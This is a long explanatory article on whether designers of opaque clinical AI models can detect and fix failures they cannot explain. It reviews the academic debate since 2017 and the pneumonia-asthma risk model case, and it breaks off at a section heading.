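# Opaque clinical AI and patient safety: can designers detect and fix failures they cannot explain?

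## What makes a clinical AI system opaque, and how can it fail?

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that applies patterns learned from past patients' data to diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. Most of it analyses images, for example to mark a possible bleed on a brain scan or measure a tumour. Other systems estimate a risk, such as the chance that a patient will develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) within hours. A newer group answers questions or drafts reports in ordinary text. Many of these systems give accurate answers, but nobody, including the people who built them, can follow how they reach those answers. Since 2017, researchers have disputed whether this limits what designers can do to keep patients safe.

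The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the medical devices it has authorised that use AI. After its update of 4 September 2026, the list held 1,614 devices, with decisions up to 29 June, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,230 of them in radiology and 154 in cardiology. The true total may be higher, since the FDA finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, according to its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page. Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025), in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, sorted 1,016 authorisations by function and found that image analysis was still the most common use, though its share had fallen.

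This count largely excludes systems that write text. Mesko reports that no authorised device uses generative AI, meaning models that produce new text or images. Such tools are still spreading in healthcare, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes the FDA's view that some or all of these uses may fall outside its oversight of devices. Aidoc's First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and drafts preliminary report text, is one product going through the FDA's process. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reports that it has a designation that brings priority review. The designation does not itself allow Aidoc to sell the product.

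### Where opacity comes from

An opaque model, or black box, is a model whose inputs and outputs anyone can see but whose way of getting from one to the other no one can follow. Older decision support programs, such as those that warn doctors about unsafe prescriptions, are not opaque. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) points out that they behave predictably because they apply rules that people wrote in advance. Written rules struggled with the breadth of information that goes into a diagnosis, and machine learning has replaced them there with a formula fitted to examples.

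The reasons a system can be opaque include secrecy, lack of technical training and complexity, according to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026). A company may keep its formula secret, a clinician may not be trained to read it, or it may be too large and complex for anyone to follow. Disclosure can solve the first problem and training the second, but neither problem affects designers, who have the formula and know how to read it. Of the three, only complexity affects what designers can find and fix, because it makes the system opaque even to them. The term *black box* can obscure this distinction. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) applies it to both proprietary and over-complicated models, while *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) uses a separate category for opacity that affects experts as well as users.

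Opacity arises from the way designers build neural networks, the models behind most image-reading systems. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations, linked by adjustable numbers called weights. The designers choose the layout, set the starting weights (usually at random) and supply labelled examples, such as scans with confirmed diagnoses. A loss function measures how far each prediction f(x) is from the true label y, often as the squared difference, (y − f(x))². The training program repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss L, replacing the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where ∇L(w) is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and η sets the size of the step. Nobody picks the final weights, which may number in the millions, and a single weight rarely corresponds to anything a doctor would recognise.

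A trained model can be opaque in two ways, which Hatherley and colleagues describe using terms from earlier philosophical work. Training opacity means that experts cannot explain how the training data produced the model's particular parameters. Inference opacity means that experts cannot explain why a given input leads to a given output. A model can have one without the other. For example, a model might store a million frequencies, each a simple count from old patient records, and combine them all into a risk score. Anyone can check where any frequency came from, so the training is clear enough, but nobody can hold a million numbers in mind to explain why Mrs Jones scored high.

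Neural networks usually have both kinds of opacity. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) trace a broad version of training opacity to the dynamics of training itself. Small differences in the starting weights can grow into large differences in the finished network, each update depends on how earlier updates changed the network, and the outcome is sensitive to the data. Designers can record every step and still not understand why the network ended up as it did. Because these properties are basic to how networks learn, Stein and Raidl suspect that some of the opacity is irreducible.

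Inference opacity makes it hard to notice that a clinical model relies on the wrong evidence. Training opacity makes it hard to plan a repair, because a designer who adds new cases and retrains the model cannot predict everything that will change. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) adds the term "update opacity" for the related difficulty users have in seeing how a revised model's reasoning differs from the previous version's.

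### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

Designers can avoid inference opacity by building an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to read what it has learned. For example, a score for the risk of falls in hospital might give two points for a previous fall, one for age over 80 and one for taking a sedative, and trigger a warning at three. A nurse can see why the score flagged a patient, and a designer can see without running any tests that it ignores eyesight.

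A post hoc explanation uses a second method to approximate how an opaque model works, without changing the model. For images, this is usually a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image that most influenced the output. For tables of clinical data, it is often SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which takes the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the patient's features. If the average predicted risk is 10% and this patient's is 25%, SHAP might attribute +9 percentage points to a blood test, +8 to age and −2 to normal blood pressure. Both are local explanations, because they concern one output. A global explanation concerns the whole model. For instance, a partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one feature, such as age, increases.

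Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that designers should build interpretable models from the outset, and that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice. Rudin's central point, which Hatherley and colleagues quote, is that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make it unnecessary, so an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations are only approximate, but reply that science makes good use of idealised models that are literally false, and that a doctor who can predict how an output would change with the input has some real understanding of the system. They also note that simple models have sometimes struggled to match black boxes on complex tasks, whereas *The Secrets of Machine Learning* doubts that a black box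 is ever necessary for a high-stakes decision.

The reply works better for a doctor than for a designer. A designer looking for a fault wants to know what the model does in unusual cases, where an approximation that is right on most inputs may be wrong.

### How designers measure accuracy

Most evidence about clinical AI comes as three numbers. Suppose a model scores seven patients between 0 and 1. The three with the disease score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the four without it score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Designers must pick a threshold above which the model raises an alarm.

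Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model does not flag. With the threshold at 0.7, the model flags two of the three sick patients and none of the healthy ones, so sensitivity is 67% and specificity is 100%. If the threshold is lowered to 0.35, the model also flags the third sick patient and one healthy patient, so sensitivity rises to 100% and specificity drops to 75%.

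AUC, the area under the curve of sensitivity against false alarms, does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Here there are 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs, and the sick patient has the higher score in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), which gives an AUC of 11/12, or about 0.92, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

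A model with a good AUC can still be useless as an alarm. If a new scanner halved every score in the example, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but at a threshold of 0.7 the model would flag nobody and its sensitivity would be zero. All three numbers are also averages, so they do not show which patients the model misses.

### Five kinds of failure

The failures that matter most here are systematic, meaning that the model repeatedly goes wrong for the same reason. The examples in the table are invented.

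| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | The model relies on a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no medical bearing on it | A model reports eye disease in photographs with a blue border, because the specialist clinic's camera adds one |
| Treatment confounding | Patients look low-risk in the data because they received intensive treatment | A model rates head injuries in people on blood thinners as minor, because hospitals had always scanned and watched those patients closely |
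| Distribution shift | Patients or equipment in use differ from those in training | A sepsis predictor built in a general ward floods a maternity ward with alarms, because pregnancy raises the pulse |
| Poor performance in a subgroup | A good average conceals a group with many errors | A model catches 90% of heart attacks overall and 60% of those in women under 50 |
| Badly chosen training target | The model learns to predict something other than what clinicians need | A model meant to find patients who need a kidney specialist learns from past referrals, and passes over the people whom doctors failed to refer |

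Opacity doesn't cause these failures. A one-page scoring rule fitted to the same records could contain all of them, and the only difference is that someone might notice the mistake by reading the rule. With a black box, a problem in the training data may become apparent only after prolonged use, as Challen and colleagues describe.

The categories overlap. A shortcut often does no visible harm until the model moves to a hospital where the feature it relies on is missing, and the failure then looks like distribution shift. According to Challen and colleagues, shift can come from unrepresentative training cases, use on patients the system was not designed for, or diseases that change over time. Designers sometimes introduce shift on purpose, for example by adding extra cases of a rare disease to the training data to help the model learn it. Without a later correction, the model will tend to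 over-diagnose that disease.

Treatment confounding is harder to catch with the usual measures. The patients on blood thinners did do well, so a model that predicts they will do well is correct on any test set from hospitals that treat such patients the same way. Harm begins when clinicians act on the prediction and reduce the care that produced those good outcomes.

Accuracy alone can be a poor training target. If 1 lesion in 100 is malignant, a model that calls everything benign is 99% accurate but misses every cancer. Challen and colleagues observe that unsure dermatologists lean towards diagnosing malignancy, which protects patients but lowers the dermatologists' apparent accuracy. Challen and colleagues recommend training systems on the harm caused by each type of error as well as on the right answer. They also want systems to decline to answer when confidence is low or information is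 missing, since any of these failures does more damage when the system presents it as a confident prediction.

### Who needs an explanation, and for what

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2024), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, stress that an explanation useful to manufacturers and auditors may give a doctor almost no information, and that one meant for patients may be of little use to the doctor. They also distinguish explaining how a model reached its output from justifying the belief that the output is correct.

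A clinician must decide whether to act on one output for one patient. Even an imperfect local explanation can help. In one experiment that Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring cite, radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the black box alone, because they were better at telling when to follow the model and when to overrule it. A patient may want to know the grounds for a diagnosis and whether the doctor stands behind it. Designers need to know where the model errs across thousands of patients, what the errors have in common, and which change to the data, the model or its permitted use would reduce them. Evidence that an explanation helped radiologists therefore does not show that it would help designers.

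Designers' work on failures involves detection (noticing that a system fails), explanation (knowing why it fails) and mitigation (reducing the harm). Suppose a stroke detector runs in ten hospitals, and an audit finds a sensitivity of 70% in one and 92% in the rest. Detecting this failure requires only the system's outputs and confirmed diagnoses. The explanation might be that technicians at that hospital take thicker scan slices. Mitigation could mean switching the detector off there, changing the scanner settings, or retraining on thicker slices.

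Designers can switch it off without explaining the failure. The other two remedies require an explanation or a lucky guess, and only with the explanation would the designers know that an eleventh hospital with the same scanner settings will have the same trouble. Explanation can also prevent a failure, as when someone reads a rule in an interpretable model and sees that it is dangerous before it affects any patient. The three groups who raised the alarm in 2017 and 2019 feared that designers of opaque systems lose this help, and their opponents answer that careful testing can work without explanation. The two sides therefore disagree about whether designers can detect and mitigate failures that they cannot explain.

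## What did the authors who raised the worry argue?

Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) stated the worry about designers most plainly, in a summary of other people's work. In *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, they wrote that a number of authors feared that opacity limits "the capacity of designers to identify and mitigate risks to patients". They cited three papers: one on the unintended effects of machine learning on medical practice, one on explaining predictions to doctors and patients, and one on social media.

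Sparrow and Hatherley qualified the worry as soon as they raised it, noting that doctors prescribe drugs such as lithium without knowing how the drugs work, a comparison they took from the philosopher Alex London. They concluded that if only medical outcomes matter, AI's opacity is no different from other gaps in medical knowledge. Their own objections to opacity concern relations between people. They argued that patients who want a say in their treatment need answers about it, and that people whom a hospital treats differently because of a machine's output deserve reasons they can assess.

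In the same paper, Sparrow and Hatherley point out that a model can be biased even when every group is well represented in the training data, so designers may not be able to remove bias by choosing and testing their data carefully. If diabetes behaves differently in different ethnic groups, for example, a single model fitted to all of them may suit none. They also warn that one system could end up reading every chest X-ray, so that a single fault could affect hundreds of thousands of patients. Doctors who had lost the skill to read X-rays, or who trusted the machine too much, would be slow to notice. Designers would then be the main safeguard, and any limit on what they can detect would matter more.

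### Flaws that may escape engineers

*Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning in Medicine* (Cabitza, Rasoini and Gensini, 2017), a two-page opinion article in the medical journal *JAMA*, is the closest of the three papers to Sparrow and Hatherley's summary. Cabitza and his colleagues describe four problems with decision support built on machine learning. Doctors who rely on it may lose skills. Digital records leave out context that is hard to write down. Experts often disagree about the diagnoses used as correct answers in training, and developers usually ignore that disagreement. The fourth problem, covered in two paragraphs, is the black box.

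The argument in those paragraphs is that the reasons for a model's outputs are inscrutable "not only by physicians but also by the engineers who develop them". Researchers comparing several models for predicting deaths from pneumonia could trace a dangerous error about patients with asthma because one model had explicit rules, but they could not check the other models this way. Developers who judge models purely by accuracy are moving towards more opaque ones, such as neural networks, so similar subtle flaws "may be difficult or impossible to prevent or detect".

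Cabitza and colleagues do not specify who would fail to detect the flaws. They have just mentioned engineers, so it is reasonable to include designers, as Sparrow and Hatherley did. But the advice that follows is for doctors. Cabitza and colleagues welcome research on automatic explanations and visualisation tools, and add that doctors will still need to get better at judging the value of a machine learning aid.

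The evidence in this part of the article is thin. It consists of one case, in which the researchers caught the error, and one example of the trend towards opacity, a neural network that detects diabetic eye disease. Cabitza and colleagues give no example of a neural network that harmed patients through a flaw its designers had missed. Such examples are hard to find because nobody can report a flaw that has not been discovered, but for the same reason the article cannot show how common these flaws are.

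Cabitza and colleagues want regulators to look beyond performance figures and require proof that a system improves important outcomes compared with usual care, and that patients and physicians are satisfied with it. They do not ask hospitals to avoid opaque models. A defender of such models could accept these requirements, since a clinical trial can show that a system helps without anyone knowing how it works.

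However, a trial might not reveal a subtle flaw. Suppose that 10% of patients die under usual care, and that a new system lowers mortality to 9% for most patients but raises it to 20% for the 2% who have a rare condition. Overall mortality falls to about 9.2% (0.98 × 9% + 0.02 × 20%). The trial counts as a success, and the harm to patients with the rare condition goes unnoticed unless someone examines their results separately.

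### Trust, consent and online platforms

Watson, Krutzinna and colleagues (2019) argue in *Clinical applications of machine learning algorithms* that machine learning will succeed in medicine over the long term only if doctors and patients can understand and explain its predictions. They ask why patients should trust a treatment, and whether they can give informed consent to it, if their doctors don't know why an algorithm made the diagnosis. The article also discusses whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which had recently taken effect, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Legal scholars disagree, but Watson and colleagues see compelling reasons to recognise such a right in medicine.

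Watson and colleagues write that it would be "a mistake" for medicine to use only models that people can read, for two reasons. First, better diagnosis could prevent harm. About 12 million people a year receive a wrong diagnosis in the United States, and around half of them face potential harm. Second, they summarise the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result, as showing that no single technique is best for every problem. They infer that any attempt to fit all datasets with one family of models must fail.

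Neither reason shows that opaque models are more accurate than readable ones. The figures cover all misdiagnoses, and do not show how many more errors an opaque model would prevent than a readable one. The theorem concerns performance averaged over all possible problems, including ones that never occur, and it gives neural networks no general advantage either. Experiments are needed to find out whether readable models are less accurate on medical data. Rudin argues that they can often match black boxes on structured clinical data, such as tables of test results.

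Watson and colleagues come nearest to a warning about safety when they write that clinicians are "right to be sceptical of inscrutable models". Their main fear here is overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of an unrepresentative sample, and they too use the asthma case as an example. They see the danger in "naively accepting" a black box's output, and they ask who would be liable for a wrong diagnosis. Their warning is for the people who use a model, and it leaves open whether the people who build it could have found the error.

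Watson and colleagues treat designers as the people who must supply explanations to others. They call on data scientists, who are used to pursuing accuracy, to reorder their priorities completely. They label global explanations "model-centric" and local ones "subject-centric". They want model-centric explanations because a model that outperforms doctors may have found something new about a disease, and because understanding the model would build doctors' trust. These explanations could also show designers that a model relies on a shortcut, but Watson and colleagues do not pursue that use.

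They also acknowledge obstacles to explaining models. Some biological datasets contain millions of variables per sample, so an explanation must give up either completeness or simplicity. Researchers disagree on how to measure whether an explanation is useful, with some favouring formal definitions and others psychological experiments. Watson and colleagues also advise some caution about openness, because publishing a model that diagnoses disease from photographs of faces could let people misuse it outside the clinic.

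The remaining paper, *Social Media, e-Health, and Medical Ethics* (2019), has the weakest connection to clinical black boxes. In the abstract, Terrasse, Gorin and Sisti list four subjects: the effect of social networks on the doctor-patient relationship, the development of online platforms for delivering care, the use of online data and algorithms in health research, and the wider effects of social media on public health. They do not mention algorithms anywhere else in the abstract, and they do not mention opaque models or the detection of errors. They do ask ethicists to examine how companies design online platforms, and how the pursuit of profit and users' attention shapes what people see.

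Gorin's comments on the paper in Colorado State University's *Healthcare, social media, and a web of moral issues* suggest the same conclusion. Gorin discusses the proprietary algorithms that social media companies use, which can trap people among others who share their views, including mistaken views about vaccines. These algorithms are secret, but that doesn't stop the companies' own engineers from examining them.

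A reply to the paper suggests one closer link to patient safety. In *Welcoming the "Intel-ethicist"* (2019), the bioethicist John Banja notes that Terrasse and colleagues examined "only social media and e-health programs" and argues that they may have exaggerated two of the problems. According to a summary by The Hastings Center (2019), which publishes the journal, one is that AI will increase errors and unfair decisions. Banja answers that healthcare providers also make errors and act on biases, and that AI systems can learn from their mistakes if ethicists oversee them. An increase in errors is a safety problem, but a different one from designers being unable to find the errors.

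Sparrow and Hatherley later returned to the safety worry with Mark Howard in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. The paper reports a concern that opacity may conceal mistaken inferences or biases that endanger patients. For this it cites the original study of the pneumonia models, the article by Challen and colleagues, and a 2021 paper by Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman, but none of the three papers from the earlier list. The new wording is also broader, since it could cover mistakes concealed from doctors, regulators or designers.

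### The argument in premises

Cabitza and colleagues give the core of an argument about designers but leave out several steps. A full version might go as follows.

1. Some clinical models have systematic faults that harm patients. (Empirical.)
2. Many clinical models are opaque even to their designers. (Empirical.)
3. Some faults escape the tests and monitoring that designers carry out. (Empirical.)
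4. People who could follow a model's workings would notice some of the faults that escape testing. (Empirical.)
5. Post hoc explanations do not reliably reveal those faults. (Empirical.)
6. Designers of opaque models therefore miss some faults that they would have found in readable models. (Follows from 1 to 5.)
7. Designers who do not know why a model fails are less able to reduce the harm. (Empirical.)
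8. Opacity therefore limits designers' capacity to identify and mitigate risks. (Follows from 6 and 7.)

Nearly every premise is a claim about how models and designers behave, so the argument depends more on evidence than on philosophy. The first two premises are fairly hard to dispute. People who think careful testing is enough must reject premise 3, or hold that the faults that testing misses are too rare or minor to matter.

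Premise 4 is most plausible for faults that contradict established medical knowledge, because someone reading a model can spot a fault only if they know enough medicine to see that a rule is wrong. Most doctors would object to a rule that treated asthma as protection against death from pneumonia. But if a model subtracted a point for a high level of some little-studied protein, a reader might not know whether this was a discovery or an accident of the data.

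Premise 7 has the least support in the three papers. Cabitza and colleagues write about preventing and detecting flaws, and Watson and colleagues do not discuss repairs. The word "mitigate" comes from Sparrow and Hatherley. A more recent article, *Stop comparing spells*, states the premise outright, arguing that black boxes "fail silently" when they move to a new population, and that medicine is coming to depend on methods which "we lack the means to repair when they fail". Training opacity gives the premise some technical basis. In their defence of post hoc explanations, Hatherley and colleagues note that even the order in which a model receives its training data can affect the result. But designers can still switch off a model they cannot repair.

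The conclusion can also be weak or strong, and Cabitza and colleagues' phrase "difficult or impossible" covers both versions. In the weak version, opacity only makes faults slower and more expensive to find, so designers can compensate with more testing. In the strong version, it makes some faults impossible to find, however much designers test. Evidence that designers have found faults in opaque models by testing would count against the strong version as a general claim, but not against the weak one.

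Neither version implies that hospitals should prefer interpretable models. That conclusion would also require weighing the faults that designers miss in opaque models against any accuracy that patients would lose with interpretable ones. Watson and colleagues weigh these and favour keeping opaque models available, while Cabitza and colleagues do not address the question.

### The replies of 2017

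The article by Cabitza and colleagues drew replies within months. McDonald, Ramagopalan and colleagues, who worked for the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb and the research firm Evidera, replied in *Unintended consequences of machine learning in medicine?* (2017). They accepted that the concerns were justified but denied that they were specific to machine learning. They argued that the examples showed poor study design or a lack of rigour, which could spoil any kind of analysis.

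Part of this dispute was about a study of 50 people reading mammograms. Cabitza and colleagues had cited its finding that computer prompts reduced the sensitivity of the more skilled readers on difficult images by 14%. McDonald and colleagues pointed out that this applied to only six readers, and that the other 44 improved on easier cancers. The neuroimaging researcher Pradeep Raamana, in a rebuttal titled *Are physicians worried about computers machine learning their jobs?*, wrote that sensitivity fell by 14.5 percentage points for the six and rose by 1.6 points for the 44. The correction is fair, but it concerns how computer advice affects doctors and has no bearing on whether designers can find a model's flaws.

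Cabitza and colleagues argued that a neural network would have hidden the error about asthma. McDonald and colleagues replied that methods already existed for estimating how much each variable contributes to a neural network's output, and in which direction, and they cited one from 2002. Such a method might well have worked in the pneumonia case, where asthma was a separate, named variable. It would help less with an X-ray, where the variables are individual pixels with no medical meaning of their own. McDonald and colleagues also conceded something to Cabitza and colleagues by relying on a way of looking inside the model. Their reply challenges premise 5, that explanation tools fall short, but gives no reason to think that testing alone would have caught the error.

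Raamana blamed design and validation. Cabitza and colleagues had written that the model could not include the context that patients with asthma had gone straight to intensive care. Raamana called this "simply wrong", since designers can encode anything that a person can write down or say aloud. They can also check a model against established facts, such as the fact that asthma does not protect people from pneumonia. Both suggestions help only when designers already know which context or fact matters, and not with flaws that no one has thought of, which are the kind Cabitza and colleagues had in mind. Raamana replied point by point on lost skills, uncertain data and missing context, but did not answer the claim that engineers cannot follow their own models.

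*JAMA* printed several letters about the article in December 2017, under the title *Benefits and Risks of Machine Learning Decision Support Systems*. Berner and Ozaydin (2017) thought the cautions deserved attention but should not hold back useful systems. Lasko, Walsh and Malin (2017) blamed the misuse of machine learning more than its methods, and called for data scientists who understand clinical medicine, according to extracts in a blog post, *JAMA follow-up* (2017).

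In another letter, Huesch objected that the article set a higher bar for AI than for new medicines or devices. London would develop the comparison with drugs two years later. Huesch added that a doctor's intuition is often a black box too. The first objection is doubtful for drugs, because drug companies generally have to run clinical trials, so asking for evidence of better outcomes would hold AI to a similar standard.

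Licitra, Trama and Hosni (2017) were the most sympathetic to the worry. They suggested treating the unintended consequences as opportunities to change machine learning methods, and agreed that much work remained before doctors could use these systems safely. According to *JAMA follow-up*, their letter discussed interpreting black boxes at length. The follow-up's author was not convinced that this was the best use of effort and cared more about fair data and ways to identify bias.

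Cabitza, Rasoini and Gensini (2017) replied in the same issue. They described opening the black box as a technical matter and expected the solutions to improve. They considered "sociotechnical solutions" more important, meaning measures that managers and policymakers would have to promote, including the better methods that Licitra and colleagues wanted and the better training for physicians that Berner and Ozaydin had proposed. This position is much milder than the claim that flaws may be impossible to detect, since opacity limits designers only temporarily if the tools for opening black boxes keep improving.

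Cabitza has since become more wary of explanations. *Painting the black box white* (Cabitza, 2022) describes a "white-box paradox", in which an explanation is wrong but clear and persuasive, and so may mislead the person it is meant to help. Earlier studies had found that explanations can make people more complacent about a machine's advice. In the *International Journal of Medical Informatics*, Cabitza (2026) argues that medical models are "often wrong in ways that matter" because of unreliable labels, badly chosen decision thresholds, inadequate performance measures and validation data that do not reflect real clinics. Designers can look for all four problems without knowing how the model works.

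## What does the pneumonia and asthma case show?

Cabitza and colleagues and Watson and colleagues both relied on the example of a model, trained on hospital records, that treated asthma as protection against death from pneumonia. The example comes from a mid-1990s research project for which the computer scientist Rich Caruana trained neural networks. Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) described the case and reanalysed the records in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

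### Choosing whom to admit

The project, based in Pittsburgh, aimed to save money by identifying pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Hospital care cost 18 to 28 times as much as home treatment, according to *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). When a patient arrived, a model would estimate their risk of death, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and send the others home with antibiotics.

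Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods of estimating the risk of death. The methods included a neural network, a program that wrote if-then rules, and logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that gives each feature a weight. The data covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. Each record had 46 features, such as age, asthma, blood pressure and X-ray findings. The team trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

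All these patients had been in hospital, so the models could learn only how likely people were to die with hospital care. The project also required an estimate of how they would do without it. Cooper and colleagues assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They acknowledged that including data on outpatients would have been better.

Ordinary testing could not check this assumption. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) reports that the project's doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients whom the model labelled low-risk. One set of rules met this target: it put 1,521 of the test patients in that group, and 15 of them died. But all 1,521 had received hospital treatment, so the test could not show whether that treatment had kept many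 of them alive.

### The rule and the decision to withhold the network

The rule-writing program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the researchers took the rule to the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real, because hospitals probably admitted asthma patients at once, possibly straight to intensive care, and the patients probably noticed breathing trouble early and came in sooner.

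In their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues state the intensive care explanation as fact but do not report how many patients with asthma were admitted to intensive care. Neither Ambrosino and colleagues nor Cooper and colleagues mentioned the asthma rule in their 1990s papers, so the story of its discovery depends on the later recollections of people who took part. The pattern itself is better supported, because Caruana and colleagues found it again in the same data.

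The rule appeared in a model that people could read, though some retellings blame the neural network for the error. Logistic regression, which is also readable, had given asthma a negative weight. The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same thing, but Caruana and colleagues describe no test that confirmed it.

The network was the most accurate model. On one of the project's two datasets it had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On the 14,199 hospital patients its lead was only about 0.02.

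The team kept the network out of the planned clinical trial because they could not tell "what other problems might also need fixing". The asthma problem alone would not have stopped them, because they knew of several possible repairs. They could retrain the network without the patients who had asthma, remove the asthma feature, or relabel those patients as deaths so that the network would rate them high-risk. But there might have been similar problems that no one had noticed. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team went ahead with logistic regression instead, in which they could change the weight on asthma to zero or a positive number.

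The project's researchers kept working on neural networks. In 2005 Cooper and colleagues, including Caruana, tested 11 models on records of 2,287 patients, some of whom doctors had treated at home. A neural network again did best, and they argued for seeking the highest possible predictive performance. They had also changed the target from death to a "dire outcome", because doctors consider more than the risk of death when they decide whom to admit. A dire outcome meant death, a severe complication, or intensive care for an emergency such as respiratory failure. The change would also have reduced the asthma problem, since a patient whom intensive care had saved from respiratory failure now counted as having had a dire outcome.

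### How treatment can reverse a risk factor

Suppose 5.4% of the patients with asthma died, compared with 11.3% of the rest. These figures are illustrative, but they would produce the overall death rate in the data if about one patient in 13 had asthma.

The odds of death are the share of patients who die divided by the share who survive. They are 0.054/0.946, or about 0.057, for patients with asthma and 0.113/0.887, or about 0.127, for the others, a ratio of about 0.45. Logistic regression adds up its weights on a logarithmic scale, so a model that used no other feature would give asthma a weight equal to the natural logarithm of 0.45, or about −0.8. This is a crude figure. If the patients with asthma were also younger, for instance, a model that included age would attribute part of the gap to age.

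Now suppose that intensive care had produced the low death rate, and that 15% of the patients with asthma would have died at home. The model's prediction and the number that doctors need are then different probabilities:

- P(death | asthma, usual hospital care) = 5.4%
- P(death | asthma, sent home) = 15%

In the records, 54 of every 1,000 patients with asthma died, but 150 would die if doctors followed the model and sent them all home. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the difference, since about 54 in 1,000 of those patients with asthma would also die.

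This is treatment confounding, which a designer could try to remove by telling the model what treatment each patient received. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) identifies the hospitals' treatment policy as the confounder here, but warns that including a confounder as an extra feature may not be enough. For example, if every patient with asthma went to intensive care, the records would contain no asthma patients treated without it. No model could then learn the risk to such patients from the data, whether or not people could read the model. Hospitals could measure that risk by sending patients home at random, but Cooper and colleagues ruled this out as unethical in 1997.

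### A readable model of the same records

For the new analysis, Caruana and colleagues used generalised additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature. Their preferred version, called GA2M, also includes contributions from some pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The outcome y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p. The function g converts p to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The baseline β₀ is about −2.1, which corresponds to the average death rate of 10.86%. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how much each value of one feature adds to or subtracts from the log odds, and each fᵢⱼ is a map that does the same for two features together, such as age and cancer. Logistic regression is the special case in which every fⱼ is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

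Anyone can work out a prediction by hand from the graphs. An age of 86 adds about 0.35 to the baseline score of −2.1, and very low diastolic blood pressure can add as much as 1. If a patient has both and their other features add nothing, the total is −2.1 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.75, a predicted 32% risk of death. If the patient also had asthma, the crude weight of −0.8 would reduce this to about 18%.

The pneumonia model has 56 such graphs, one for each of the 46 features and ten for pairs of features that the fitting program selected from 1,035. Caruana and colleagues compared the method's AUC with that of other methods on the pneumonia data and on a larger set of records used to predict hospital readmission within 30 days.

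| Model | Can people read it? | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Generalised additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests (many decision trees) | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (many decision trees, built in sequence) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The comparison does not include the old neural network, but a lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would put it near 0.86, about the same as GA2M. Caruana also describes the two as equally accurate in the 2017 talk. Doctors would therefore have lost almost no accuracy by using the readable model on these data. Both datasets are tables with named columns, so the comparison does not show whether a readable model would be as accurate on X-rays or other images.

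The new model again showed lower risk for patients with asthma. It also showed lower risk for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana's 2017 talk adds heart disease to the list, and Caruana's later slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, add an obstructed airway. Caruana thinks these patients, too, probably reach care faster and receive more aggressive treatment. In the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues say they suspect this is true for chest pain and lung disease, but that it needs further investigation.

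The chest pain graph shows how someone can read a model correctly and still not know why it contains a pattern. Caruana and colleagues call the feature "history of chest pain", which suggests a patient with longstanding heart trouble who already sees doctors regularly. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues listed it as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. Patients with that symptom might do better for reasons unrelated to heart care. A designer would need to know which description was right before deciding whether to change the graph.

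Some of what the readable model revealed was already documented. Its graph for heart rate had an odd shape, and Caruana and colleagues discovered that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. The database used zero for both normal and missing values. They call this a surprising aspect of the data, but Cooper and colleagues had described the coding in a note to their list of variables.

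### Editing a term

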